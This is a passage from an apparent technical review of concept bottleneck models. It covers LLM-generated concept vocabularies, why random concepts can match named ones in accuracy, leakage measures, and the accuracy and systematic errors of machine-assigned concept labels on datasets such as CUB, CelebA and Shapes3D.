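Researchers still use this method of prompting and filtering. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* follows the label-free method but uses a later OpenAI model, GPT-3.5. *Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model* (2026) uses GPT-4 to group the classes into broader categories, then builds one vocabulary for the categories and another for the classes.

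*Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) filters GPT-4o's suggested concepts for chest X-rays using a version of CLIP trained on medical images. This should help with findings that are rare in ordinary CLIP's training data. However, the paper's presence filter is lenient, since it keeps any phrase whose similarity to at least one training image reaches 0.2.

These methods fix the vocabulary before anyone knows which concepts will be useful together. *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors* (Feng, Kothari and colleagues, 2024) instead replaces concepts one at a time and tests each replacement on data. The method starts with a small set of concepts, usually four to ten, and repeats these steps.

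1. Remove one concept and set aside part of the training data.
2. Find which short descriptions of the remaining examples best predict the answer, given the concepts still in the set.
3. Show those descriptions to a language model and ask it for replacement concepts, phrased as questions.
4. Have the language model answer the new questions for every example.
5. Accept or reject a replacement according to how well it predicts the answers that were set aside.

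In the simplest version, with one candidate at a time, the probability of accepting it is

α = min{ 1, p(y_B | y_A, new set) / p(y_B | y_A, old set) }

where y_A are the answers for the examples the language model used and y_B are those set aside. If the new set makes y_B more likely, the method always accepts it. If it makes y_B half as likely, the method accepts it half the time. Occasionally accepting a worse concept stops the search from getting stuck, and the method combines predictions from the different sets it passes through.

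Feng and colleagues prove that, given enough data and some technical conditions, this search settles on the concepts that predict best, even if the language model's suggestions are poor. The guarantee covers only prediction. If the language model consistently misreads a concept in a way that happens to reveal the answer, the test will score that concept higher because of the mistake.

On CUB, the method gradually replaced vague concepts with useful ones. With few training images, it proposed "sharp beaks" for the buntings, a group of small songbirds. All buntings have sharp beaks, so the concept cannot separate the species. With more images, the method switched to features that differ between the species.

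A hospital also tried the method on notes about patients with heart failure. Adding four concepts from the notes to an existing model raised its ranking score for predicting readmission from 0.60 to 0.64 (95% interval 0.58 to 0.70). Four clinicians rated the relevance of the concepts from 1 to 3. The new concepts averaged 2.5, while concepts from the other methods and the existing model's own features averaged 2.1 or less. Some of the new concepts described things the hospital could act on, such as whether staff had scheduled a follow-up appointment.

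### Finding the concepts first and naming them later

A language model can suggest concepts that the images don't show or that CLIP can't detect. Two other methods avoid this by starting from the images and adding words at the end.

Prasse, Knab and colleagues (2024), in *DCBM*, cut images into regions with software that detects or outlines objects. They use up to 50 images per class, or all of them for CUB. CLIP converts each region into an embedding, and a clustering algorithm sorts the embeddings into 2,048 groups. The centre of each group is a concept. One CUB group consists of legs, and another of birds perched upright on tree trunks. An image's score for a concept is

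a_j(x) = ⟨f(x), c_j⟩ / ‖c_j‖²

where f(x) is the image's embedding and c_j is the centre of group j. Each concept then takes its name from the closest entry in a list of common English words.

The names can be odd. For a photograph of a hockey rink, one of the most important concepts was "thirds", apparently because a hockey game has three periods. Prasse and colleagues advise readers to trust a concept's picture more than its name, but the pictures can also mislead. Their model correctly identified an ambulance using concepts named "med", "kit" and "injection", none of which was visible, and the second most important concept was a stethoscope.

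They also tested whether concepts respond to the right image. They put a test image in a two-by-two grid with three others, took its five most important concepts, and measured how much of each concept's heat map fell on the test image. Chance would give 25%. The average was 65% for a dataset of scenes but only 34% for CUB. Different bird species share many features, so some spread onto the other images is legitimate. The test cannot show whether a concept for legs responds to the legs, because any part of the right photograph counts.

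Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Discover-then-Name*, look for concepts inside CLIP itself. They train a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds each CLIP embedding from a small number of reusable pieces. For an embedding a, it minimises

‖W_Dᵀ h − a‖² + λ‖h‖₁, where h = max(0, W_Eᵀ a)

The first term penalizes reconstruction error, and the second keeps most entries of h at zero. W_E and W_D are learned weights, and each nonzero entry of h adds one direction from W_D to the reconstruction. Rao and colleagues treat each direction as a concept and name it with the closest of 20,000 common English words. One direction, named "asleep", responded to sleeping animals of several species.

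The autoencoder is trained without a task or labels, so the same concepts can serve many datasets. In a user study, people found these concepts more consistent than CLIP's original units, though consistency fell for concepts whose names fitted less well. Single words describe a bird only coarsely, since "yellow" does not specify which part is yellow. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* points out that nobody can choose the vocabulary in advance, because the concepts are named after training. An expert who wants the model to consider wing bars has to rely on the autoencoder finding them.

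### How generated lists compare with human ones

The vocabularies for CUB differ greatly in size.

| Source | Concepts for CUB |
|---|---|
| Human list, as most bottleneck models use it | 112 |
| Full human list | 312 |
| Label-free method | 211 |
| LaBo | 10,000, or 50 per species |
| DCBM | 2,048 |
| Bayesian search | 4 to 10 for each family of birds |

Larger vocabularies make accurate models easier to build but are much harder to check. LaBo's accuracy across its 11 datasets rose from 79.0% with one concept per class to 85.7% with 50. A birder could review 112 concepts in an afternoon but not 10,000. Oikarinen and colleagues allow each class only 25 to 35 non-zero weights so that a person can read the explanation.

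Several experiments compare a generated concept list with a human one on CUB. In the next table, the models in the first two rows identify all 200 species, while those in the last two only distinguish species within the same family. The accuracies in the last two rows are averages over 37 families.

| Comparison | Generated list | Human list | What else differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-free method and an earlier model with expert concepts | 74.3% | 59.6% | Training method |
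| LaBo and an earlier CLIP-based model | 71.8% | 52.6% | Training method |
| Bayesian search and the 312 human concepts | 68.0% | 65.8% | Search method and who labelled the images |
| A fixed list of 370 label-free concepts and the 312 human concepts | 55.5% | 65.8% | Who labelled the images |

The models in the first two comparisons differed in more than their vocabularies, so the gains may not be due to GPT-3's concepts alone. LaBo, for example, normalises the label predictor's weights, which alone added more than 4 points to its average accuracy across datasets. Both models with generated vocabularies also used soft scores, which are prone to leakage. High accuracy is weak evidence for a vocabulary in any case, since even meaningless concepts can produce it.

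Feng and colleagues' comparisons are more informative because their concept values are mostly yes or no. Under that restriction, the fixed generated list did worse than the human one, and only the search that tested its concepts on data did as well. The search's 2.2-point lead over the human list is well within the margin of error, with 95% intervals of 61.4–74.7% and 59.1–72.5%. But people labelled the human concepts, while a language model labelled the generated ones, so the fixed list's weak result could come from poor concepts or from wrong labels for good ones.

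## Why do meaningless concepts give high accuracy?

A bottleneck model can classify images well with meaningless concepts if it has enough of them. *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2023) showed this on CUB by replacing GPT-3's phrases with phrases made of one to five random English words. CLIP scored each phrase against each photograph, and a linear label predictor learned to name the species from the scores. With 512 phrases, the random ones did as well as GPT-3's. Cutting the number to 256 made little difference, but cutting it to 64 sharply reduced the random phrases' accuracy.

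The team also tried phrases made of one to three random colours followed by "wings", which suited birds but closely resembled one another. These phrases did worse than random words when the vocabulary was large and better when it was small. Variety seems to matter more than relevance when there are hundreds of concepts.

In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) replaced named concepts with random ones. A frozen network turned each image into a list of numbers, its activations, and each "concept" was a randomly weighted sum of those numbers. They trained only the linear label predictor. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and CUB, accuracy approached that of the same network without a bottleneck as they added random concepts. Models with named concepts from GPT-3.5 and other sources were only marginally more accurate than models with the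 same number of random concepts.

### Solving for the activations

Each concept score gives one equation about the activations, and with enough equations the activations can be worked out. Suppose a network describes each photograph with just two activations, a₁ and a₂, and answers "species A" when a₁ − 2a₂ is positive. A developer inserts two concepts with arbitrary weights and names them after Roman law:

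"magistrates": s₁ = 2a₁ + a₂

"emperors": s₂ = a₁ − a₂

A photograph with activations 3 and 1 scores 7 for "magistrates" and 2 for "emperors". Adding the equations gives 3a₁ = 9, so a₁ = 3, and the second equation then gives a₂ = 1. The same steps work for any photograph, so the original rule can be rewritten in terms of the scores:

a₁ − 2a₂ = (5s₂ − s₁) / 3

A label predictor with a weight of 5/3 on "emperors" and −1/3 on "magistrates" therefore always gives the same answer as the original network. Ordinary training on species labels can find these two weights without solving any equations. For this photograph, the model's explanation would be that "emperors" contributed +3.3 and "magistrates" −2.3.

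The method fails if the concepts repeat each other. With weights of 4 and 2, "emperors" would always score twice as much as "magistrates", and the second equation would add no information. Random weights are almost never proportional like this, but the weights for similar phrases nearly are, which fits the results for coloured wings. Yan and colleagues suggest that CLIP's embeddings of random words point in nearly perpendicular directions, so each one adds new information.

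Fewer concepts than activations are enough when the activations depend on one another. If a network has three activations but the third always equals the sum of the first two, two concept scores are enough to determine all three. More generally, if the activations lie in an m-dimensional subspace, m non-redundant concept scores determine them, however many activations the network has.

### What the proof assumes

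Schmalwasser and colleagues turn this into a formula for rebuilding the activations a from the concept scores c:

a = U (PU)⁺ σ⁻¹(c)

Here P holds the random concept weights, U describes the subspace, σ is any function applied to the weighted sums to produce the scores, and the symbol ⁺ marks the pseudoinverse, which solves the equations. The proof rests on three assumptions:

1. The activations lie exactly in a flat, m-dimensional subspace.
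2. The original classifier is linear until its last step, which converts its outputs to probabilities.
3. There are at least m random concepts, and σ is reversible.

Under these conditions, some label predictor reproduces the original network's answers exactly. The proof does not show that training will find it.

The first assumption is the least realistic, since activations more plausibly lie near a curved surface. For that case, the team cites a version of the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which describes how well random projections preserve distances between points. The number of concepts needed grows in proportion to the dimension of the surface, but only with the logarithm of the number of activations. With enough concepts, images that were far apart stay far apart in the concept scores, so a classifier can still separate them. However, if the surface is curved, recovering the original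 activations may take a more flexible label predictor than the usual linear layer.

In the experiments, a trained linear decoder was enough to rebuild the activations from the random scores, and its error fell steadily as the number of concepts increased.

An earlier theorem needs no low-dimensional subspace. Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, consider a network with d activations and a linear classifier with weights w. They prove that k random concepts can reproduce the classifier's output with an expected squared error of at most

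λ (1 − k/d) ‖w‖² when k < d, and 0 when k ≥ d

where λ is the largest variance of the activations in any direction. With 512 activations, 64 random concepts lower this limit by only an eighth, 256 halve it, and 512 bring it to zero. Yan and colleagues' 256 random phrases did better than a halved error might suggest, probably because the label predictor only has to rank the right species first and does not need every class score to be exact.

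### Why accuracy cannot certify a vocabulary

If a model with a generated vocabulary is nearly as accurate as an ordinary network, its concept scores have kept most of the information the task needs. That accuracy doesn't show that the scores match their names, and it is weaker evidence of a match when the vocabulary is larger. Common versions of CLIP describe an image with 512 to 1,024 numbers, while LaBo has 10,000 phrases for CUB. This may also explain why accuracy hardly changed when Oikarinen and colleagues regenerated their ImageNet vocabulary, since both versions contained more than 4,300 concepts.

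A stricter test replaces the trained label predictor with the correct rule for deriving labels from the true concepts. Schmalwasser and colleagues did this with computer-drawn objects that differ in shape, colour and texture. They trained the concept predictor to recognise concepts such as "striped" from abstract patterns that looked quite different from the objects. On the objects, its concept predictions were right 77% of the time. The trained label predictor still classified every object correctly, but the correct rule classified only 21% correctly, compared with about 3% for guessing. The trained label predictor had learned to compensate for the bad concepts, so final accuracy alone did not reveal them.

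In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) argue that a linear label predictor lets models bypass the bottleneck, so they insert a non-linear layer between the concept scores and the label predictor. They claim that accuracy then faithfully reflects whether the concepts are relevant. In one comparison, the layer lowered accuracy from 88.0% to 82.3%, and training the model to imitate a linear one without a bottleneck raised it to 85.6%. But the reconstruction proof also covers non-linear scores if the function is reversible and the label predictor is flexible enough to undo it, so the safeguard depends on keeping the label predictor simple.

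*Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* also proposes checking a vocabulary before training by measuring the entropy of the concept scores. Entropy is lower when the scores concentrate on a few concepts, and lower is supposed to be better. The paper compares CUB's human-written bird attributes with terms from a Wikipedia page on Roman law. The bird attributes had lower entropy with three of the four VLMs, but with CLIP the supplement reports 4.456 for the bird attributes and 4.422 for Roman law, so a developer using this measure with CLIP would have chosen the legal terms.

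### Limiting the concepts behind each answer

Srivastava and colleagues keep accuracy as the test but restrict how many concepts the label predictor can use. Their number of effective concepts (NEC) is the average number of non-zero weights per class:

NEC = (1/C) Σᵢ Σⱼ 1{Wᵢⱼ ≠ 0}

where C is the number of classes and Wᵢⱼ is the weight of concept j for class i. A model with 500 concepts has an NEC of 5 if each class uses only five of them.

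The table shows task accuracy at an NEC of 5. VLG-CBM is the team's own method, which trains the concept predictor on labels from an object detector. The first four columns use CLIP's image network, and the last uses a network already trained to recognise CUB's 200 species. LaBo and the method from Yan and colleagues both work only with CLIP.

| Concepts | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | CUB | CUB, bird-trained network |
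|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLG-CBM | 88.6% | 65.7% | 59.7% | 60.4% | 75.8% |
| Label-free method | 84.1% | 56.5% | 52.9% | 31.4% | 53.5% |
| LaBo | 78.7% | 44.8% | 24.3% | 42.0% | – |
| Random | 67.6% | 29.5% | 18.0% | 25.4% | 68.9% |
| Yan and colleagues' method | 53.7% | 14.6% | 3.8% | 3.6% | – |

With CLIP, most of the named vocabularies give higher accuracy than the random one under the limit. The gap narrows when each class can use more concepts. On ImageNet, VLG-CBM's lead over random concepts is 42 points at an NEC of 5, but averages 23 points over six NEC levels from 5 to 30.

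Yan and colleagues' method comes last largely because every class in it uses every concept, so an NEC of 5 leaves only five concepts to distinguish all 200 bird species. The other methods can choose a different five for each species.

In the last column, random concepts beat the label-free method by 15 points. The network had already learned to separate the 200 species, so even arbitrary combinations of its activations probably carried a lot of information about them. The random model also had 512 concepts to choose from, while Oikarinen and colleagues generated 211 for CUB. NEC counts only the concepts a class uses, not all those available, so a large vocabulary is still an advantage.

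A low NEC makes the displayed explanation more complete. Many models show only the five strongest reasons for an answer, so Srivastava and colleagues deleted all but the five largest weights for each bird species and checked how many predictions changed. For models trained without a limit on NEC, 49% changed with the label-free method, 81% with LaBo and 98% with Yan and colleagues' method. For VLG-CBM, trained with an NEC of 5, only 0.12% changed.

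A short explanation can still rely on concepts that no one can check in a photograph. When LaBo was restricted to an NEC of 5, its strongest reason for one answer was that the bird was not "sometimes called the 'sea sparrow'", and another reason was the bird's call.

A low NEC doesn't rule out meaningless concepts either. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) replaced all of VLG-CBM's concept names with random text before the labelling step, and gives examples in which the model still predicted the right class using only one or two concepts. This happened because VLG-CBM looks for a concept only in images of the classes linked to it, so even a nonsense label can reveal the class. NEC limits how many concept scores the label predictor can combine, but a single score is enough if the labels used to train it already reveal the class.

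### Where the argument stops

The choice of concepts matters a great deal when there are few of them, so these results don't show that named concepts are useless. Yan and colleagues searched the phrases GPT-3 wrote about CUB's species for the 32 that best separated those species, and reached 60.3% accuracy, compared with 40.6% for a random 32 of them. But a well-chosen set may still not describe the species accurately. When they instead searched phrases GPT-3 had written for ImageNet's classes, 32 of them did just as well, at 60.4%. Some of those phrases may have fitted CUB's species, since ImageNet includes many birds.

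Equal accuracy also doesn't mean that two models work the same way. A model with random concepts has to rely on information unrelated to their names, while one with named concepts may be using what the names describe. Telling the two apart requires checking the concept scores directly or using one of the leakage measures.

The reconstruction argument applies least to a small bottleneck with accurate labels. The ten concepts for knee X-rays, for example, generally can't determine hundreds of activations. Independent training limits the problem further. But even a small bottleneck can leak information, as Mahinpei and colleagues found with two concepts about digits.

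Rounding the scores also blocks exact reconstruction. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) reports tests on synthetic data with concepts irrelevant to the answer. Accuracy was high with unrounded (soft) scores but fell to about 50%, no better than guessing, with rounded (hard) ones. Rounding probably prevents less reconstruction when the vocabulary is large. Each rounded score still places the activations on one side of a boundary, and hundreds of boundaries together can narrow down where they lie.

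## How accurate are concept labels assigned by AI models?

A concept vocabulary is of little use until someone labels which images show each concept. For CUB, crowd workers supplied 312 labels for each of 11,788 photographs, about 3.7 million in all. Few projects can afford that, so many developers use surrogate labels, which come from an AI model instead of a person.

### Three ways to label a photograph

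Suppose the concept is "striped chest" and the photograph shows a sparrow. CLIP turns the photograph into one embedding and the phrase into another, then measures the angle between them:

score = cos( e_V(image), e_T(phrase) )

A CLIP score measures how well a phrase fits a whole photograph of a bird. It has no natural cut-off between "present" and "absent", and it doesn't show which part of the bird matched. The label-free method trains its concept predictor to follow these scores. LaBo passes them straight to the label predictor, so it has to run CLIP on every new image.

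VLG-CBM instead uses Grounding DINO, an object detector that accepts any phrase. The detector draws boxes around possible matches for "striped chest" and gives each box a confidence between 0 and 1. The label is "present" if at least one box's confidence exceeds a threshold. A higher threshold prevents some false detections but misses more real stripes. Because each "present" label comes with a location, VLG-CBM can also train on crops of the boxes, which makes the concept predictor less likely to rely on the background.

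The third method is to ask a multimodal model, one that reads images and writes text, whether the photograph shows a striped chest. The label can be the model's yes or no, or the probability it gives to "yes". This takes one question per concept per image. Labeling CUB, with 112 concepts and about 4,800 training photographs, takes more than half a million questions, which is a reason to use a small model.

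### How well the labels match the reference

Most comparisons change both the vocabulary and the labeller, but *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* keeps each dataset's existing vocabulary and changes the labeller. The paper calls the reference labels expert annotations, although amateurs labelled one of the datasets, CUB.

Precision is the share of a labeller's "present" labels that are correct, and recall is the share of the concepts actually present that it finds. The team averaged both over the concepts in three datasets. These include Shapes3D (computer-drawn objects in coloured rooms, 42 concepts) and CelebA (photographs of celebrities, 39 concepts).

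| Labeller | Shapes3D, precision | Shapes3D, recall | CelebA, precision | CelebA, recall | CUB, precision | CUB, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 32% | 30% | 58% | 65% | 53% | 58% |
| Grounding DINO | 18% | 64% | 56% | 54% | 97% | 90% |
| LLaVA-Phi3, a small multimodal model | 13% | 13% | 69% | 67% | 92% | 66% |

Every Shapes3D picture has one wall colour, floor colour, object colour, size and shape, so five of the 42 concepts are true of it. Random labels would therefore have a precision of about 12%, and LLaVA's 13% is barely better. Grounding DINO found most of the true concepts, but only by also marking many false ones as true.

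The Trento team suspects that the models struggle because computer-drawn rooms look unlike their training images. The vocabulary probably contributes too, because it distinguishes azure from blue and navy blue, and a "slightly big object" from a "big object". A person who hadn't seen the full range of sizes couldn't assign those size labels either. Some CelebA concepts, such as "attractive" and "big nose", are matters of opinion, so a model that disagrees with the dataset's labels isn't always wrong.

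The labels in the CLIP row come from small classifiers, one per concept, that the team trained on CLIP's embeddings because CLIP doesn't give yes-or-no answers. The row therefore doesn't directly measure the raw similarity scores that the label-free method and LaBo learn from.

Grounding DINO's result on CUB is the best evidence for machine labelling in the table, but it is almost too good. The rough breakdown of Saralajew and colleagues' audit, given earlier, implies that the crowd workers' "present" labels match the class-level list with about 54% precision and 68% recall. If the reference labels for Grounding DINO were also class-level, as they usually are for these 112 concepts, the detector matched the species lists far better than the crowd workers did.

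One possible explanation is that the labelling used each bird's species. If the Trento team kept VLG-CBM's usual rule of searching for a concept only in images of classes linked to it, and took those links from the species lists, Grounding DINO could hardly have labelled an absent concept "present". LLaVA was certainly given the species, because the preprint's appendix shows that each question began by naming the image's class. A model told that an image shows a black tern can answer "black wings" without detecting them. Such labels can be correct for the species but wrong for an unusual individual.

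*Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* takes more care to keep an image's class from influencing its concept labels. It collects "present" and "absent" labels for each concept on only a subset of images. It draws both likely and unlikely examples of the concept from across the classes, so that the concept doesn't become a stand-in for one class.

### What models learn from these labels

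The Trento team then trained bottleneck models on each kind of label and scored them in five ways. Task F1 measures how well the models predict the final answer: whether a Shapes3D object is a red pill, whether CelebA records a celebrity as male or female, or which species a CUB photograph shows. The concept score, an area under the curve (AUC), measures how well a model's outputs for a concept separate images that have it from images that don't.

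LEAK is the team's own measure of leakage. It first sorts the concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the answer, weakest first. For each number ℓ from 1 to k, it trains two linear classifiers to predict the answer from the first ℓ concepts. One classifier receives the true values and the other receives the model's scores. The difference in F1 is

gap(ℓ) = F1(first ℓ scores) − F1(first ℓ true values)

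and the final figure is

LEAK = Σ max( gap(ℓ), 0 ) / (k · Z)

where Z is 1 minus the average F1 from the true values. Suppose there are two concepts. The true values give an F1 of 0.5 with the first concept and 0.7 with both, while the model's scores give 0.8 and 0.7. The gaps are 0.3 and 0, Z is 0.4, and LEAK is 0.3 / (2 × 0.4), or about 0.38. The weakest concept shouldn't have been so informative.

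Disentanglement asks whether each score is informative about one concept only. The team trained a random forest to predict the true concepts from the scores and recorded how much each prediction relied on each score. If P_ij is the share of score i's importance that goes to concept j, then

Dᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ P_ij log_k P_ij

This is 1 if score i helps predict only one concept and 0 if it helps predict all k concepts equally. The model's overall value is the weighted average of these values across its scores.

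The fifth measure, the oracle impurity score, compares how well the model's score for each concept predicts the other concepts with how well that concept's true value predicts them. It is not in the table below, but the models trained on reference labels had the best oracle impurity score on all three datasets.

| Dataset | Labels and method | Task F1 | Concept score | LEAK | Disentanglement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
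| Shapes3D | Reference labels, plain | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.18 | 0.99 |
| Shapes3D | LLaVA, plain | 0.54 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Shapes3D | CLIP, LaBo | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.28 |
| Shapes3D | CLIP, label-free | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.28 |
| Shapes3D | Grounding DINO, VLG-CBM | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| CelebA | Reference labels, plain | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.74 |
| CelebA | LLaVA, plain | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.39 |
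| CelebA | CLIP, LaBo | 0.97 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.28 |
| CelebA | CLIP, label-free | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.29 |
| CelebA | Grounding DINO, VLG-CBM | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.92 | 0.21 |
| CUB | Reference labels, plain | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| CUB | LLaVA, plain | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CUB | CLIP, LaBo | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| CUB | CLIP, label-free | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| CUB | Grounding DINO, VLG-CBM | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.02 | 0.60 |

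The concept scores are hard to interpret. Guessing gives a standard AUC of 0.5, so a score of 0.17 would mean that the model ranks images backwards so reliably that reversing its ranking would make a decent detector. Neither the 2025 preprint nor the definition in the 2026 journal version mentions any rescaling. The numbers would make more sense as 2 × AUC − 1, which is 0 for guessing, or as the area under a precision–recall curve, where guessing scores roughly the concept's frequency, but both explanations are speculative. Readers can use the column to rank models on the same dataset, but not to tell how far any of them is from guessing.

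The fairest comparison is between the first two rows for each dataset, because those models use the same type of network. The other methods use different ones, and LaBo did badly on CUB partly because it alone lacked a network already trained on birds. Replacing the reference labels with LLaVA's lowered the concept score much more than task F1, so a developer who checked only the final answers would see little or no harm from the switch. On CUB, the concept score fell from 0.91 to 0.43, while task F1 fell from 0.69 to 0.66. On CelebA, the concept score fell from 0.75 to 0.51, while task F1 did not change.

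VLG-CBM's results on CUB show that this drawback isn't inevitable. Its concept score of 0.79 and disentanglement of 0.60 are far above those of the other machine-labelled models, as expected from the accuracy of its labels. Yet its task F1 is lower than that of the label-free model, whose concepts are much worse.

### Why human labels sometimes leak more

The model trained on reference labels also leaks. Its LEAK of 0.10 on CUB is the highest of the five models, and on Shapes3D two machine-labelled models score lower than its 0.18. The Trento team warns that a model that predicts the answer badly will have a low LEAK for that reason alone. This probably explains the lower scores of the two Shapes3D models, whose task F1 is 0.54 or less.

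It doesn't explain the label-free model's result on CUB. That model identifies birds about as well as the model with reference labels, but its LEAK is 0.01. The comparison with true concepts offers a likely explanation. CUB's class-level values identify the species, so no model's scores can beat a classifier that has enough of those values. LEAK then counts the gap as zero, even if the scores carry a lot of information beyond what their concept names describe. The label-free model probably depends on such information, since its concept score is only 0.25.

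On CelebA, the true concepts don't fully determine gender, so LEAK has more room to detect leakage. Classifiers predicted gender better from all five models' concept scores than from the true concept values, even when they used all 39 concepts, so the scores held information about gender that no concept on the list expresses. In the model with reference labels, much of the leakage came from the scores for "big lips" and "bald".

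LLaVA's LEAK of 0.99 on CelebA may partly come from how the team worded the prompt. The class was the person's recorded gender, and the prompt named it before asking about each concept. If the stated gender influenced LLaVA's answers about beards and make-up, the concept predictor would have learned to detect gender under those concept names. The disentanglement results fit this explanation, since "goatee" and "wearing lipstick" were among that model's most entangled concepts. Repeating the experiment without the class name would test it.

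### When labelling errors cancel out

The amount of error in a set of labels doesn't determine how much harm it does. Schmalwasser and colleagues derive a condition under which a concept predictor can learn the right concept from wrong labels. They assume that a frozen network turns each image x into features f(x) and that a linear layer turns the features into a concept score ĉ. For the usual losses, the training signal from one image is proportional to

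(ĉ − c) f(x)

where c is the label. If the score is too high, training lowers the weights on whichever features are active in that image.

Now let c̃ be the machine's label and c* the true one. Training on machine labels stops when the signals balance, so that

E[ (ĉ − c̃) f ] = 0

At that point, the true labels would give an average signal of

E[ (ĉ − c*) f ] = E[ (ĉ − c̃) f ] + E[ (c̃ − c*) f ] = E[ (c̃ − c*) f ]

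Training has already brought the first term to zero, leaving only the average product of the labelling error and the features. If that is also zero, further training on the true labels would not change the weights, and the predictor is as good as one trained on correct labels. This happens when every label is right, but also when the errors are unrelated to the features.

Suppose one feature is +1 for photographs with water and −1 for the rest, and a VLM tends to label photographs with water "boat" even when they have no boat. Out of eight photographs, it makes this mistake on two. Each mistake contributes +1 × +1, so the average is 2/8, or 0.25. The positive value means that the weight on water is too high, and the model has partly learned to predict "boat" from water. Adding more photographs labeled with the same bias won't correct this. If the VLM had instead added a false boat to one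 of the two photographs and missed a real boat in the other, the contributions would have been +1 and −1 and cancelled out.

Random flips don't satisfy the condition exactly, though Schmalwasser and colleagues treat them as if they did. A flip can only turn "present" into "absent" or the reverse, so its direction depends on the true concept, and the errors are therefore related to any feature that reveals the concept. The effect is mostly harmless. If labellers flip a share γ of the labels at random, the average label for an image is

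γ + (1 − 2γ) c*

With γ = 0.25, a well-trained predictor gives the concept a score of 0.75 when it is present and 0.25 when it is absent. The predictor is less confident, but its scores stay on the correct side of 0.5, and training does not push it to rely on water.

### A test on coloured shapes

Schmalwasser and colleagues tested the idea on Elements, the set of computer-drawn objects from the previous section. The task is to identify which of 36 combinations, such as a red striped square, an object shows. They trained models on true labels with 25% random noise and on labels from three AI models. One of the three was DINOv3, a 2025 image network that they paired with text embeddings and used like CLIP.

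The table compares each concept predictor with the labels it learned from and with the true labels. It also compares the trained label predictor with the correct rule for turning concepts into answers. Direction similarity is the cosine between a concept's learned weights and the weights learned from true labels.

| Labels | Match with those labels | Match with true concepts | Answers, trained label predictor | Answers, correct rule | Direction similarity |
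|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, with 25% noise | 75% | 98% | 100% | 98% | 0.02 |
| CLIP | 79% | 56% | 99% | 54% | 0.05 |
| DINOv3 | 85% | 58% | 100% | 78% | 0.05 |
| Grounding DINO | 74% | 85% | 100% | 4% | 0.02 |

When the training labels contained random noise, the concept predictor matched only 75% of them, because random flips can't be predicted, but it matched 98% of the true concepts. When trained on CLIP's labels, it matched more of its training labels but only 56% of the true concepts. In every row of the table, the trained label predictor still named nearly all the objects correctly.

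Grounding DINO's concept labels are 85% accurate overall, but applying the correct rule to them gives only 4% accuracy, barely above the 3% expected from guessing. The detector labelled triangles and the colour blue perfectly but often failed to detect the other concepts. Each object has only one shape, one colour and one texture, so most concepts are absent from it. As with the bird labels, overall concept accuracy can therefore be high even when a model misses the few concepts that identify the object.

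The direction similarities are close to zero for the 98% accurate model as well as for the bad ones, so on this evidence the measure doesn't separate faithful concepts from unfaithful ones. Schmalwasser and colleagues don't explain this result. The features may overlap so much that very different weights can produce nearly the same scores, or the label-free method's unusual loss may lead to different weights from those of the method that produced the reference directions.

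To check that the VLMs' errors were systematic, the team measured how strongly the errors correlated with the network's features. Many of the correlations were significant, while random flips had only about as many significant correlations as expected by chance. The slight dependence described above probably didn't show up in the random flips because individual features carry too little information about any one concept.

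The team suggests ranking labellers by their average strength of correlation, which was 0.142 for Grounding DINO, 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3. This puts Grounding DINO, with the lowest average, first, although its model did worst under the correct rule. The differences are small, and computing the figure requires true concept labels for at least some images.

Errors on real photographs were also systematic. For the first 50 concepts in CUB, the mistakes of all three AI models correlated with image features, while random flips of 40% of the labels did not. However, if the reference labels came from the majority vote, some of the apparent mistakes may be correct descriptions of birds that look different from the rest of their species. The vote's errors are systematic in the same way, since they involve females, young birds and hidden body parts.

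### Why random flips still ruined the bird models

Random errors seem almost harmless on Elements, but Park and colleagues found that flipping 30% of CUB's concept labels cut species accuracy from 74% to 23%. Several differences between the experiments could explain why the results differ, but neither team tested whether they do, so what follows is inference.

The derivation applies to training on unlimited data, where chance has no effect. Errors cancel only over many examples, and CUB's 30 or so training photographs per species are too few for them to cancel reliably at high flip rates, as calculated earlier.

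The derivation also covers only a linear layer on fixed features, which has limited capacity to memorise individual labels. A concept predictor whose whole network is trained has much more capacity to do so.

The two teams also evaluated the concepts differently. The 98% figure for answers on Elements came from applying a correct rule to the predicted concepts. Park and colleagues' label predictor had learned from corrupted concept lists, so much of the damage came from outside the concept predictor.

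If this account is right, a machine labeller that gets 10% of its labels wrong could do more lasting damage than careless people who get 20% wrong, as long as the people's mistakes are random.

### Borrowing human labels from other images

Developers can avoid machine labels by training the model to recognise concepts on another dataset that people have already labelled. A popular choice is Broden, a large collection of images with labels for objects, parts, colours and textures. A model could learn "striped" from Broden's fabrics and then look for stripes on birds. The risk is covariate shift, where the concept means the same thing but looks different in the new images.

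Schmalwasser and colleagues tested this on Elements with accurate labels throughout, changing only the images that the concept predictor learned from.

| Source of the concept examples | Concept accuracy there | Concept accuracy on the task's objects | Answers, correct rule | Direction similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The task's own single objects | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.96 |
| Groups in which every object has the concept | 100% | 70% | 99% | 0.97 |
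| Groups in which at least one object has it | 82% | 89% | 85% | 0.57 |
| Abstract patterns | 98% | 77% | 21% | 0.47 |

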